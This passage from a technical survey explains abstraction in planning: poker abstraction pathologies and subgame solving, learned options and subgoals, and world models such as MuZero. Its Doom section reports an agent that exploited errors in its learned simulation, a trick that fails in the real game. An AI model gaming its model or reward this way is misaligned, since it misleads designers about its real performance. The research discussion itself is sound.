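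These programs did well in competition because their opponents couldn't look up their probabilities and made similar simplifications themselves. Slumbot and Act1 played each other almost evenly, although the counter-strategy won about 700 more per hand from Slumbot than from Act1. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who almost always chooses rock will tie on average with one who chooses completely at random, even though the first player is much easier to beat.

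Human experts didn't find weaknesses this large either. In 2015, a team of professionals beat Claudico, another program based on abstraction, by 91 per hand. People in the poker world considered that a huge margin, but it was less than a thirtieth of what the counter-strategy won from each of the four competition programs.

### When a finer abstraction is worse

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that adding card groups and bet sizes to the small game can make the resulting strategy more exploitable rather than less. The paper illustrates this with a game in which one player picks a row of a table and the other picks a column at the same time, and the entry where they meet gives the row player's winnings.

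| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The row player's best strategy is to choose B eight-ninths of the time, which guarantees an average of at least 5.33. If a smaller version of the game contains only row B and column c, its solution is always to choose B. In the full game this guarantees 5, so the exploitability is only 0.33.

A finer version adds row A. Against column c, A wins 8 and B wins 5, so the solution is now to always choose A. In the full game, the opponent replies with d and the row player wins nothing. The extra option raises the exploitability to 5.33 because it lets the row player take advantage of a restriction on the opponent that exists only in the model.

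Adding options for the opponent can also produce a worse strategy. If the small game contains both rows but only columns a and b, any strategy that chooses B at least five-eighths of the time is a solution. All of these solutions guarantee at least 3.75 in the full game, and one of them is the perfect strategy for that game. If we add column c, the only solution is to choose B six-elevenths of the time, which guarantees only 3.27 in the full game.

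The same thing happened in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. A small version in which both players could tell all three ranks apart produced a strategy for the first player with an exploitability of 360 thousandths of a bet per hand. When neither player could tell a jack from a queen, the figure fell to 272. When neither could tell any of the ranks apart, it rose to 756, so a coarser abstraction was not always better.

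A small game can have several equilibria, and the solver might have found a bad one. To check, Waugh and colleagues computed the least exploitable equilibrium of each version. With all three ranks distinct, that equilibrium was still exploitable for 358.

They also proved that refinement is safe in one case. If the small game simplifies only one player's options and information, and leaves the opponent's exactly as they are in the full game, then a finer abstraction never makes that player's strategy more exploitable. (The proof assumes that the players never forget anything they knew earlier in the hand.) The solver is then looking for

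max over the player's available strategies of [min over all the opponent's strategies of the player's winnings].

A finer abstraction gives the player more strategies to choose from, so the maximum can't be lower. If the small game also simplifies the opponent, the minimum covers only some of the opponent's replies and may leave out the most damaging one, like column d.

Results from Leduc hold'em suggest that a full model of the opponent is valuable. A player who had one but couldn't see the rank of their own card until the shared card appeared had an exploitability of 219. A player without that restriction but with a simplified model of the opponent was more exploitable, at 346 to 491. However, a game that is too large to solve is usually still too large after simplifying only one side.

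Waugh and colleagues expected such reversals to be common in larger poker games too, while Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, call them rare. Neither group measured how often they occur in full Texas hold'em. In the early years of the competition, the program that had solved the largest small game usually won, but winning matches is poor evidence of low exploitability, as Slumbot and Act1 show.

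### Recomputing during play

Two programs improved on this method in 2016 and 2017: DeepStack (mainly from the University of Alberta and universities in Prague) and Libratus (from Carnegie Mellon University). During play, both recompute their strategy for the part of the game they have reached, in much finer detail than would be feasible for the whole game.

Chess programs have always done this, because the best move in chess depends only on the current position. In poker it also depends on what the opponent could have done earlier. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains why with a coin game. Ann tosses a coin, and only she sees how it lands. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can play, and Ben guesses how it landed. If he is right, she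 pays him a dollar. Otherwise, he pays her a dollar.

Ben should guess tails three-quarters of the time. Playing is then worth exactly as much to Ann as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and she can't gain anything overall. If we swap the two sale prices, Ben should guess heads three-quarters of the time instead. The guessing part of the game hasn't changed, so he can't work out his best strategy from that part alone.

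A player who takes the shortcut of assuming that the opponent has followed the rough strategy from the small game so far can be exploited. Suppose that in Ben's rough solution Ann plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The coin is then heads 60% of the time when she plays, so Ben always guesses heads. But Ann can sell whenever the coin lands heads and play whenever it lands tails, which earns her 75 cents a round.

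The safer method first calculates how much the opponent could win with each possible hand against the rough strategy. When the program recomputes its strategy, it gives the imaginary opponent the option of taking that amount instead of playing on. The program then has to find a strategy that doesn't let the opponent win more than before with any hand, so the result can't be more exploitable than the rough strategy.

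Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on shorter versions of poker in which they could compute exploitability. In a two-round game with hands sorted into 30,000 groups, the rough strategy had an exploitability of 41. The shortcut raised this to 397, though it worked well in most of their other tests. The best safe method reduced exploitability to 19. A version that estimated each hand's value under perfect play, instead of using its value against the rough strategy, reduced it to 9 but lost the guarantee.

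Such estimates can be accurate even when the strategy they come from is weak. In one game, a version 0.02% of the full size gave the first player a strategy that an opponent could beat by 112 per hand. But the same version gave an estimate of 35 per hand for the second player's winnings under perfect play, and the correct figure was 37.

Recomputing also avoids translating bets. In another test, the small game included bets of half the pot and the whole pot but not three-quarters of the pot. A program that translated the missing size to its neighbors had an exploitability of 1,465. When it instead added the opponent's actual bet and solved the rest of the hand again, its exploitability fell to 119.

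For the first two rounds of betting, Libratus played a strategy computed in advance for a smaller version of the game. From the third round, it considered its exact cards and solved the rest of the hand again after every bet by its opponent. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists and won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

DeepStack recomputes its strategy at every decision and discards it after each move, keeping only the probability that it would hold each hand given its own actions so far, and a limit on what the opponent could win with each hand. The next calculation uses the exact size of the opponent's bet. Early in a hand, DeepStack can't calculate to the end of the hand, so it looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of each hand from there. Moravčík and colleagues trained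 the main networks on 11 million random poker situations. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes when looking ahead. This reduces each calculation to about ten million decision points, which take under five seconds to process on one graphics card.

DeepStack therefore still uses an abstraction, but it simplifies only what might happen later and describes the current situation exactly. Similarly, people in the maze experiments seemed to fill in each obstacle as their imagined route reached it.

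The counter-strategy that had beaten the older programs lost at least 350 per hand to DeepStack in every setting tested. It lost 775 when using the 56 actions in the last two rounds, a setting in which it had won 2,403 from the program without card groups. This is good evidence that recomputing fixed the older programs' weaknesses. It doesn't show that DeepStack is close to perfect, because the same counter-strategy lost 536 to a program that an exact best reply could beat by 90.

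Moravčík and colleagues proved a bound on exploitability for a version of DeepStack that considers every bet size. If the network's estimates have an error below ε and each calculation runs for T rounds, exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. Considering only a few bets, as the real program does, voids this guarantee. DeepStack did beat a group of 33 professionals by 492 per hand over about 45,000 hands, but they had no access to its probabilities. For both DeepStack and Libratus, exploitability in the full game is unknown.

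### Better and cheaper groupings

Fu and colleagues found that the standard ways of grouping hands discard too much information late in the game. These methods classify a hand by what might still happen, so after the last shared card they consider only how often it would win, tie or lose against random opposing cards. They can then distinguish at most 20,687 kinds of hand, down from about 2.3 million one round earlier, even though the number of really different hands has grown to 2.4 billion. Two hands with the same odds of winning, tying or losing against random cards may do very differently against the cards an opponent would still hold after three rounds of betting.

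If the classification also records how the hand looked in earlier rounds, it can distinguish about 639 million kinds of hand. Fu and colleagues tested this on a three-round poker game with 40 cards, where adding the history raised the number of distinguishable hands in the last round from 3,957 to 51,228, out of 62,020 that really differ. The strategy computed with the history was nearly as hard to exploit as one computed with no loss of information, while the one computed without it did much worse. However, their method can't reduce the 639 million kinds to a number that a given computer can handle, so grouping them further will require another method.

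*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a language model to decide which hands are similar. Li and Huang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the rules of a game in plain words. The model proposed a few features, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one, and scored every hand from 0 to 1 on each. An ordinary clustering program then dropped the redundant features and sorted the hands into groups. Li and Huang tested the groups on two poker endgames by solving each simplified game and calculating the exact exploitability of the resulting strategy.

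With 20 groups, the strategies were on average 28% more exploitable than those based on the usual measure of hand strength, but they were 22% less exploitable with 50 groups and 62% less with 100. A method that also accounts for how much each hand's strength may change with the last card did clearly better at 50 groups, but it needs a program that can evaluate every hand. Two smaller language models mostly did worse than the usual measure.

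This bears on the objection that finding a good abstraction requires solving the problem first. Li and Huang called the language model only about a dozen times, and it never searched the game. It may have reproduced advice from poker books, so they also tested it on a betting game they invented about planetary rovers. In that game, strategies based on the model's groups were between 8% and 34% less exploitable than strategies based on a simple ranking of the rovers. This is evidence that a model can find a useful abstraction from the rules of an unfamiliar game, at least when the game is small and its rules are written down.

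*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) describes LAMIR, which learns both the rules of a game and an abstraction of it from records of play. LAMIR sorts each player's possible situations into a limited number of groups, then plans ahead in this simplified model during the game. Its main test was Goofspiel, a bidding game in which players learn who won each round but not what the other player bid. At some points, more than 10¹⁸ hidden states are consistent with what both players know, far too many for methods like DeepStack's to handle.

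On versions of Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards, LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of its games against a strong learning program that doesn't plan ahead. In much smaller games, where exploitability can be calculated, LAMIR was also less exploitable than that program if it had enough groups. The large games were measured only by win rate, so LAMIR could have exploitable weaknesses there like Slumbot's. It can't yet play poker because it doesn't model chance events such as the dealing of cards.

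### Leaks without an adversary

Exploitability is measured against an opponent who targets a strategy's weakest point every time. Suppose a flaw loses 100 points in a situation that arises by chance once in 10,000 tries. The average loss is then 0.01 points. An opponent who can create the situation at will, for example by betting three-quarters of the pot, can make the average loss thousands of times larger.

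A robot that delivers parcels may face slippery floors, but it has no opponent looking for its weaknesses. Value loss is the more relevant measure for such a robot because it counts each weakness only as often as it occurs. The grid-world experiments, which also had no opponent, found losses far below the theoretical worst case. The losses of over 3,000 in poker are therefore a poor guide to how much an agent loses through abstraction when it has no opponent.

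Many settings have no official opponent but contain people who adapt. A spam filter that ignores images will do well until spammers start putting their text in images. Spammers can send thousands of messages and keep whatever gets through, without seeing the filter's probabilities. Researchers have found ways to beat Go programs that are much stronger than any human. But poker programs have lost little in competition because of their weaknesses, so an adversary won't necessarily find a weakness soon.

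A planner can also run into leaks in its abstraction without anyone steering it toward them. The row player chose A because the model lacked the reply that made A a bad choice. In the Tower of Hanoi example, the robot chose to solve the lock because its model left out the disks. A planner that compares many options tends to pick those whose value its model overestimates, so it can run into leaks more often than if it chose at random.

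Without an adversary, though, such mistakes are easier to correct. Once the robot has learned how long the lock takes, it can fetch the key next time, and no opponent will move the key in response. If the robot makes thousands of similar trips, its average performance will be a fairly good measure of how well its abstraction works in that building. That average may not apply in another building where almost every door has such a lock.

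## Grid and robot navigation: subgoals that networks learn from prediction

In most of the cases so far, people chose the subgoals. Sutton and colleagues chose the hallways, and Meyerson and colleagues defined one step of the Tower of Hanoi as one move. An agent that needs a person to divide up each new problem will accomplish little in an unfamiliar world, so researchers have long tried to build agents that form useful options during training. Lintunen and Machado (2026) observe in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that in practice options are still often "given, not discovered".

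### How learned options collapse

In option-critic, a well-known method that Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup published in 2017, the designer fixes the number of options, and the agent learns from the task's reward what each option does and when it stops. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach often produces degenerate options. For example, the agent may switch options at every step, so that each option is just a single action, or use one option for the whole task, and neither makes planning easier.

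The reward gives the agent little reason to avoid this. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting an option for a better one never lowers the expected value, so an agent with accurate values loses nothing by reconsidering at every step. Long-lasting options save computation and can speed up learning, but the task's reward doesn't include either benefit.

### Predicting where an agent is going

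Kobayashi and colleagues at Google looked for options inside a network trained to predict what other agents will do next. If an agent is heading for a red square, a network that represents that goal can better predict the agent's next ten moves. Training a network to predict single moves might therefore lead it to represent subgoals.

The first environment is a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight colored cells, which the agent has to visit in a particular order. An attempt ends if the agent steps on the wrong color or uses up its 100 moves. The colors come in four fixed pairs, each of which counts as one subgoal, and every training task is a sequence of three pairs. In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot has to visit colored areas on a four-by-four board. It has to set the torque in each of its eight joints at every step, for up to 500 steps, because it has no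 single action such as "move left".

The training data were recordings of capable agents. For the grid, the researchers calculated the shortest routes. For the robot, they trained an expert that received directions to its next target and completed 80% of the training tasks. The recordings included what the agents observed and did, but no rewards or labels for their goals.

The test tasks are harder. The grid test has six pairs in a row, and none of its transitions between pairs occurs in the training tasks. For example, if the agent continues after the first pair in training, it always goes to the third or fourth, but in the test it must go to the second. The agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise.

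### Finding the subgoal inside the network

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to extract information from a network's internal activations. Kobayashi and colleagues trained probes at each layer of the six-layer grid network to identify the recorded agent's current subgoal. Accuracy jumped from about 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four subgoals. Part of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because an agent's first moves toward red may be the same as its first moves toward green. The probes assigned higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent continued moving.

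A probe shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also tested whether they could control the network through it. Let e be the list of activations at one layer. A controller is a matrix U that changes e to

e + Ue

before the next layer receives it. They trained one controller for each subgoal, using the true labels and leaving the network itself unchanged. With the right controller active, the network's predicted actions led to that subgoal. When the researchers activated the controllers in the right order, the network completed the test tasks with a high success rate, although its training had contained only shorter tasks with different transitions.

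Controllers worked best near the middle of the network. Probes could still decode the subgoal from later layers, but by then the network had probably done much of the computation that turns it into a specific action.

### Discovering subgoals without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate controllers without any labels. At each step it proposes a code, which is a list of eight numbers, and sets a switch β between 0 and 1. The code in use at step t is

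zₜ = βₜ × (proposed code) + (1 − βₜ) × zₜ₋₁.

A β near 0 keeps the old code, and a β near 1 replaces it. Another part of the metacontroller converts the code into a matrix U.

During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including the future, so it can use the end of a stretch to infer which color the agent was heading for at the beginning. It is trained to make the first network's predictions as accurate as possible. Training also penalizes the amount of information in its codes, to keep it from encoding every future move. A subgoal such as "go to blue" serves both objectives because it helps predict many moves and the metacontroller has to pass it on only once.

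In both environments, the switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to about 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoals. The jumps matched the subgoal changes almost perfectly, even though training had no separate term to discourage switching.

This worked only because the first network was frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning of the recording. The combined system could meet its training objective without using separate subgoals.

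The metacontroller also became worse at discovering subgoals as the recorded agents made more random moves. The first network still learned to represent subgoals when some of the moves were random.

Individual codes steered the robot only moderately well. The researchers took codes that had been active when the robot reached a given color and inserted them partway through runs on other boards. This raised the share of runs that reached that color from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in training, the share rose from 10% to 24%.

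### Learning from rare rewards

In the last stage, a new policy replaces the part of the metacontroller that receives information from the future. The policy receives only past information, and its actions are codes. After it picks a code, the frozen networks control the agent until the switch fires, and then the policy picks again. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal reinforcement learning. They compared it with four alternatives over 30 runs each.

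| Method | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, which reinforces single actions | Almost never succeeds, does not learn |
| CompILE, an older method that learns options from recordings | Stays near zero |
| Internal reinforcement learning, both networks trained together | Stays near zero |
| Internal reinforcement learning, new code at every step | Succeeds more often at first, does not improve |
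| Internal reinforcement learning, full version | High success rate |

None of the four alternatives learned the tasks within a million attempts. Kobayashi and colleagues describe their method as many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary fine-tuning, but an exact ratio can't be calculated unless ordinary fine-tuning eventually succeeds. They also measured the robot's success relative to the expert, which completed only 70% of the test tasks, so a robot with a perfect score would still fail 30% of them.

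Longer decisions help in two ways. First, they make the reward easier to find. When the pretrained network sampled single actions, it completed a test task only about once in a million attempts. It was good at reaching colors but kept to the sequences it had seen in training. If the grid agent instead chose each of its six subgoals at random from the four available, and always reached the one it chose, it would succeed on average once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, or about 244 times in a million.

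A success that involved fewer decisions is also easier to learn from. After a rewarded run, the algorithm makes all the choices in that run more likely, whether or not they mattered. A robot run of 500 steps involves 4,000 separate torque settings, but with internal reinforcement learning the robot needs only four codes, or 32 numbers in total, to visit four colors. For a simplified case with one code per run, Kobayashi and colleagues calculated that the noise in each update grows with the number of steps if the algorithm reinforces single actions, but not if it reinforces the code. The agent that picked a new code at every step found the reward fairly often at first but failed to improve, which suggests that exploring with codes is not enough if there are still too many decisions.

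### What the recordings supplied

Kobayashi and colleagues built both environments out of reusable subgoals, and the recorded agents were already pursuing them one after another. A network could therefore infer the subgoals from the agents' behavior, but these experiments don't show that it can invent subgoals from nothing.

The experiments also don't measure how much value the agent loses by using the abstraction. The reward depends only on visiting the right colors in time, so a detour doesn't lower it unless the agent runs out of steps. The policy can choose only among the behaviors that its codes produce. If the target were an uncolored cell, the agent would probably have the same trouble as the robot that had only hallway options when its goal was in the middle of a room.

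The networks were small and learned only navigation, so Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution. They suggest trying the method on reasoning in language models. In related work, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (*Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, 2026) derive changes to a language model's activations from successful reasoning, keep a small, varied collection of them, and apply them when they suit a new problem. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, 2026) divided more complicated recordings, including some from Minecraft, into skills and combinations of skills without using labels. In a proof of concept, these skills made later reinforcement learning faster and more stable.

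### Options from the shape of the environment

Wayfarer, the agent that Lintunen and Machado built, finds its options without demonstrations. It plays Atari games from the images on the screen and learns features that change slowly as it moves around. In the four-room grid, one such feature might be low throughout one room and high throughout the next, and change mainly in the hallway between them. For each feature u, Wayfarer learns one option that raises it and one that lowers it. The reward for the first is

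u(a few steps later) − u(now),

and the reward for the second is the negative of this. An option that raises the feature takes the agent through the hallway, so Wayfarer can learn something like the hallway options without anyone marking the hallways.

A countdown timer also changes slowly, but the agent can't affect it. An option based on the timer would earn its reward whatever the agent did. Lintunen and Machado therefore train the features partly to infer which actions the agent took, which favors information about things the agent can control.

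The features and options improve each other. Early options take the agent to places it would rarely reach by acting at random, and its observations there improve the features. Wayfarer also keeps all its single actions. It seems to prefer them in more familiar places and to prefer options at the edge of the area it has explored, so the options don't limit its final policy as they do in internal reinforcement learning.

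On ten Atari games with rare or long-delayed rewards, Wayfarer achieved the best results of any agent that learns from a single stream of experience. The largest gains were in games that require long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Each of its options has a fixed probability of ending at every step, which prevents them from all collapsing into single actions but means the designer still decides how long they last on average.

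### Learned abstractions for writing code

Language models can express abstractions in words. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, a study from Apple, start with a theory of why this should help. Suppose that training narrows an agent's choices to a set Z of useful actions, some of which may last many steps. The value loss then has two parts:

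V* − V^π = (V* − V*_Z) + (V*_Z − V^π).

V* is the value of the best policy overall, V*_Z is the value of the best policy that uses only Z, and V^π is the value of the policy the agent learns. The first part is the loss from leaving actions out of Z, and the second is the loss from not yet using Z as well as possible.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed to find a good set of skills grows roughly in proportion to the size of the smallest set that is nearly sufficient for every task. An agent that needs 100 skills instead of 1,000 therefore needs about a tenth as many demonstrations. They also derived a limit on the number of learning rounds. This limit falls when actions last longer, for the same reason that longer options speed up value iteration.

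The RA3 method treats each line of a Python program as a single action and a comment as an abstraction that covers the lines after it. At each line, the model can either continue with the code or first write a short comment, such as a note that a breadth-first search follows. Each comment incurs a fixed penalty, but the model earns a reward if the comment makes the original programmer's next lines easier to predict. The model then trains on the code with its new comments.

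The penalty has to be tuned. When it was too small, the model wrote a comment at nearly every line. At 0.2, the model stopped writing comments, and RA3 became ordinary next-token training. At the chosen value of 0.05, the model commented on fewer than 40% of lines.

The table shows the average share of problems that each model solved on its first attempt, across four coding benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training on the same code | RA3 |
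|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3% | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% |

The advantage over ordinary training is between four and five percentage points for the two smaller models but only 1.2 for the largest. The RA3 models also learned faster and reached higher scores in later reinforcement learning. But the models still write their programs token by token, and a comment may help just because it gives them more text to work from, so the results are only indirect evidence for the theory about fewer and longer decisions.

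### Subgoals in words, and the old collapse

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of up to seven billion parameters to set their own subgoals. At each turn, the model writes whether it will keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. To put a clean cup in a cabinet, for example, it might first aim to find the cup, then to clean it. The model receives no examples of good subgoals. Training assigns credit to each subgoal over all the actions taken under it, and to each action separately.

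With the largest model, HiPER completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it completed 83.3%, compared with 75.2%. It reached an 80% success rate on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while ordinary methods took about 140. The success rate rose especially sharply on tasks that involve putting away two objects, from 79.2% to 95.5%. A language model's training text already describes how people divide up housework, so the model can probably discover these subgoals much more easily than an agent that starts with pixels.

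Peng and colleagues found that their models switched subgoals often at first and then learned to keep one for several turns. But Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, applied HiPER to a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the old collapse returned. By the end of training, the model was replacing a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. HiPER trains the switching decision by comparing the estimated value of a new subgoal with the value of continuing, without accounting for how long the current subgoal has lasted.

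The proposed remedy, STAC, adds a small penalty for switching subgoals too early and another for keeping one too long, with two and eight turns as the rough limits. In ALFWorld, early switches fell to 7% of turns, and subgoals lasted about four turns on average. The success rate rose from 83.3% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop. These are averages over three runs, and the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the ALFWorld improvement runs from 0.2 to 16 percentage points. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the ALFWorld success rate rose from 28.6% to 52.1%.

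In STAC, RA3 and Wayfarer, the agent works out its own subgoals or options, but the designers still use a penalty or a fixed stopping probability to influence how long these last.

### OaK: agents that keep making new subgoals

Sutton's OaK architecture (short for "options and knowledge") is a plan for an agent that never stops creating abstractions. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps, which a household robot could follow like this:

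1. It constructs a feature, such as whether the light is on.
2. It sets itself the subtask of turning the light on.
3. It learns an option for this, which takes it to the switch and presses it.
4. It learns a model of the option, like the predictions that the planner used for the hallway options.
5. It plans with the model, for example by turning on the light before it looks for the keys.

The robot can then build new features from the ones it has and repeat the process. Every part of the agent keeps learning throughout its life. In internal reinforcement learning, by contrast, the main network stays frozen and the subgoals come from other agents' behavior.

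Sutton explained the reasons for this design in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he argued that designers can't supply every abstraction in advance for a world too big to model, and that the agent has to find them while it is running. Learned abstractions can help an agent do well in such a world without making it optimal. How close to optimal an OaK agent would come is an open question.

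Sutton concedes that important parts are missing. Neural networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn new things, and researchers have lacked a reliable solution for 40 years. Sutton gave this as the main reason there are no large-scale examples of OaK. Researchers also need a good way for agents to generate new features from existing ones. Wayfarer carries out part of the cycle, since it turns features into subtasks and subtasks into options while it plays, but it doesn't learn models of its options or use them to plan.

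## Go, Doom and Minecraft: planning with a learned model

An OaK agent would learn where its options lead and plan with those predictions. Several existing systems do something similar, usually with single actions. They learn a world model, a network that predicts what happens next from the current situation and a proposed action. They then plan with the model, or practice inside it as if it were the real environment. Nobody has to write down the environment's rules, but errors in the model can lead to bad plans.

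### What the model has to get right

A model of a video game could try to predict every pixel of the next frame, but most pixels have no bearing on which action is best. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs to calculate values. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same results in the Bellman equation. For a policy that takes action a in state s, and a value function V, a learned model with rewards r̂ and probabilities p̂ therefore has to satisfy

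r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The two sides can be equal even if the model predicts the wrong next state. Suppose that moving left takes a robot to cell A, but the model predicts cell B. If both cells are worth 5 points and the model predicts the correct reward for the move, the mistake doesn't affect the robot's choice.

A model may give correct values for everything the agent usually does but wrong values for a plan it has never tried. Adding policies to the set on which the model must be correct rules out more models. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a version of the principle that compares the long-run values of policies instead of single updates. If a model gets these values right for every deterministic policy, an agent that plans perfectly with it will act optimally, but training a model on the agent's own experience doesn't guarantee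 this.

### MuZero's three functions

The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It learns three functions:

1. The representation function turns what the agent observes, such as a Go position, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
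3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and how promising each action is.

MuZero chooses a move by applying the dynamics function repeatedly (800 times per move in board games) to explore possible continuations. It uses the prediction function to select which continuations to explore and to estimate how good they are.

In training, MuZero starts from a position in recorded play, feeds the next five actions through the dynamics function and compares its predictions with the recorded rewards, the later results and the choices made by its search. The hidden state can represent a position in any way that helps predict rewards, values and good moves, and it need not contain enough information to redraw the board.

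MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, received the rules of each game and could simulate moves exactly. MuZero matched it in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best system in 42 of them. More search helped much less in Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept up with AlphaZero even when both searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate there.

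### Doom: an agent that beat its own simulation

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulation of the video game Doom. In their scenario, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

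First, an agent that moved at random played 10,000 games. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to use the recent past and the player's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. It assigned probabilities to a range of possible outcomes, so it could serve as a simulated game in which the same action sometimes led to different results. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a tiny controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers to survive as long as possible in this simulation.

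In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that often stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as playing the model instead of the game. The controller could also see the predicting network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare seeing this state to having access to the game engine's memory as a player.

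They then varied a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness the simulation adds when it picks the next outcome. For each temperature, they trained a controller in the simulation and tested it on 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
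| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random movement | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent got a nearly perfect score in the simulation and did slightly worse than random movement in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the simulation.

Added noise helped for two reasons. At low temperatures, the simulation almost always picked the most likely outcome, which at any given moment was that a monster didn't fire. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn from. More randomness made them fire again. It also made tricks unreliable, because a movement that made a fireball disappear once might not work the next time, while dodging still worked. But with too much noise, the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, and it learned less.

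Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing agents in the real game, because the agents with the highest simulated scores failed there. Even their best agent was inconsistent, averaging 1,092 steps with a standard deviation of 556.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The Doom agent searched only for high scores, but the model's errors were an easy way to get them. How much a planner overestimates the plan it chooses depends partly on how many plans it compares.

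Suppose every available plan is worth exactly 100 points, and the model's prediction for each plan is either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, depending on a coin toss. With one plan, the error averages zero. With two plans, the planner picks one whose prediction is too high unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, the chosen plan looks 5 points better than it is. With ten plans, at least one prediction is almost certainly too high, and the average overestimate is nearly 10 points.

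Real errors vary in size, so a planner with more options will also find larger errors. The table assumes independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Plans compared | Average prediction for the chosen plan | Actual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 105.6 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 100 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 125.1 | 100 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 132.4 | 100 | 32.4 |
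| 1,000,000 | 148.6 | 100 | 48.6 |

The planner overestimates the plan it chooses, but it loses nothing here because all the plans are equally good. Now suppose there is also a familiar plan worth 105 points, which the model predicts exactly. If the planner compares it with one unfamiliar plan worth 100, it makes the wrong choice 31% of the time, and with ten such plans this rises to 97%.

More search can still be worthwhile. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will look about 46 points better than average and actually be about 23 points better. If the errors are three times as large, the chosen plan will look about 102 points better than average but actually be only 10 points better. This calculation assumes small, independent errors. The Doom agent did much worse than the calculation suggests because its model made enormous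 errors in situations that were rare in the training data, and the agent could steer toward those situations.

MuZero faces the same problem, but its search mostly avoids unfamiliar situations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 80 MuZero agents trained on three simpler tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout). The agents' models predicted rewards accurately over short horizons, but the errors grew with each further step and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take.

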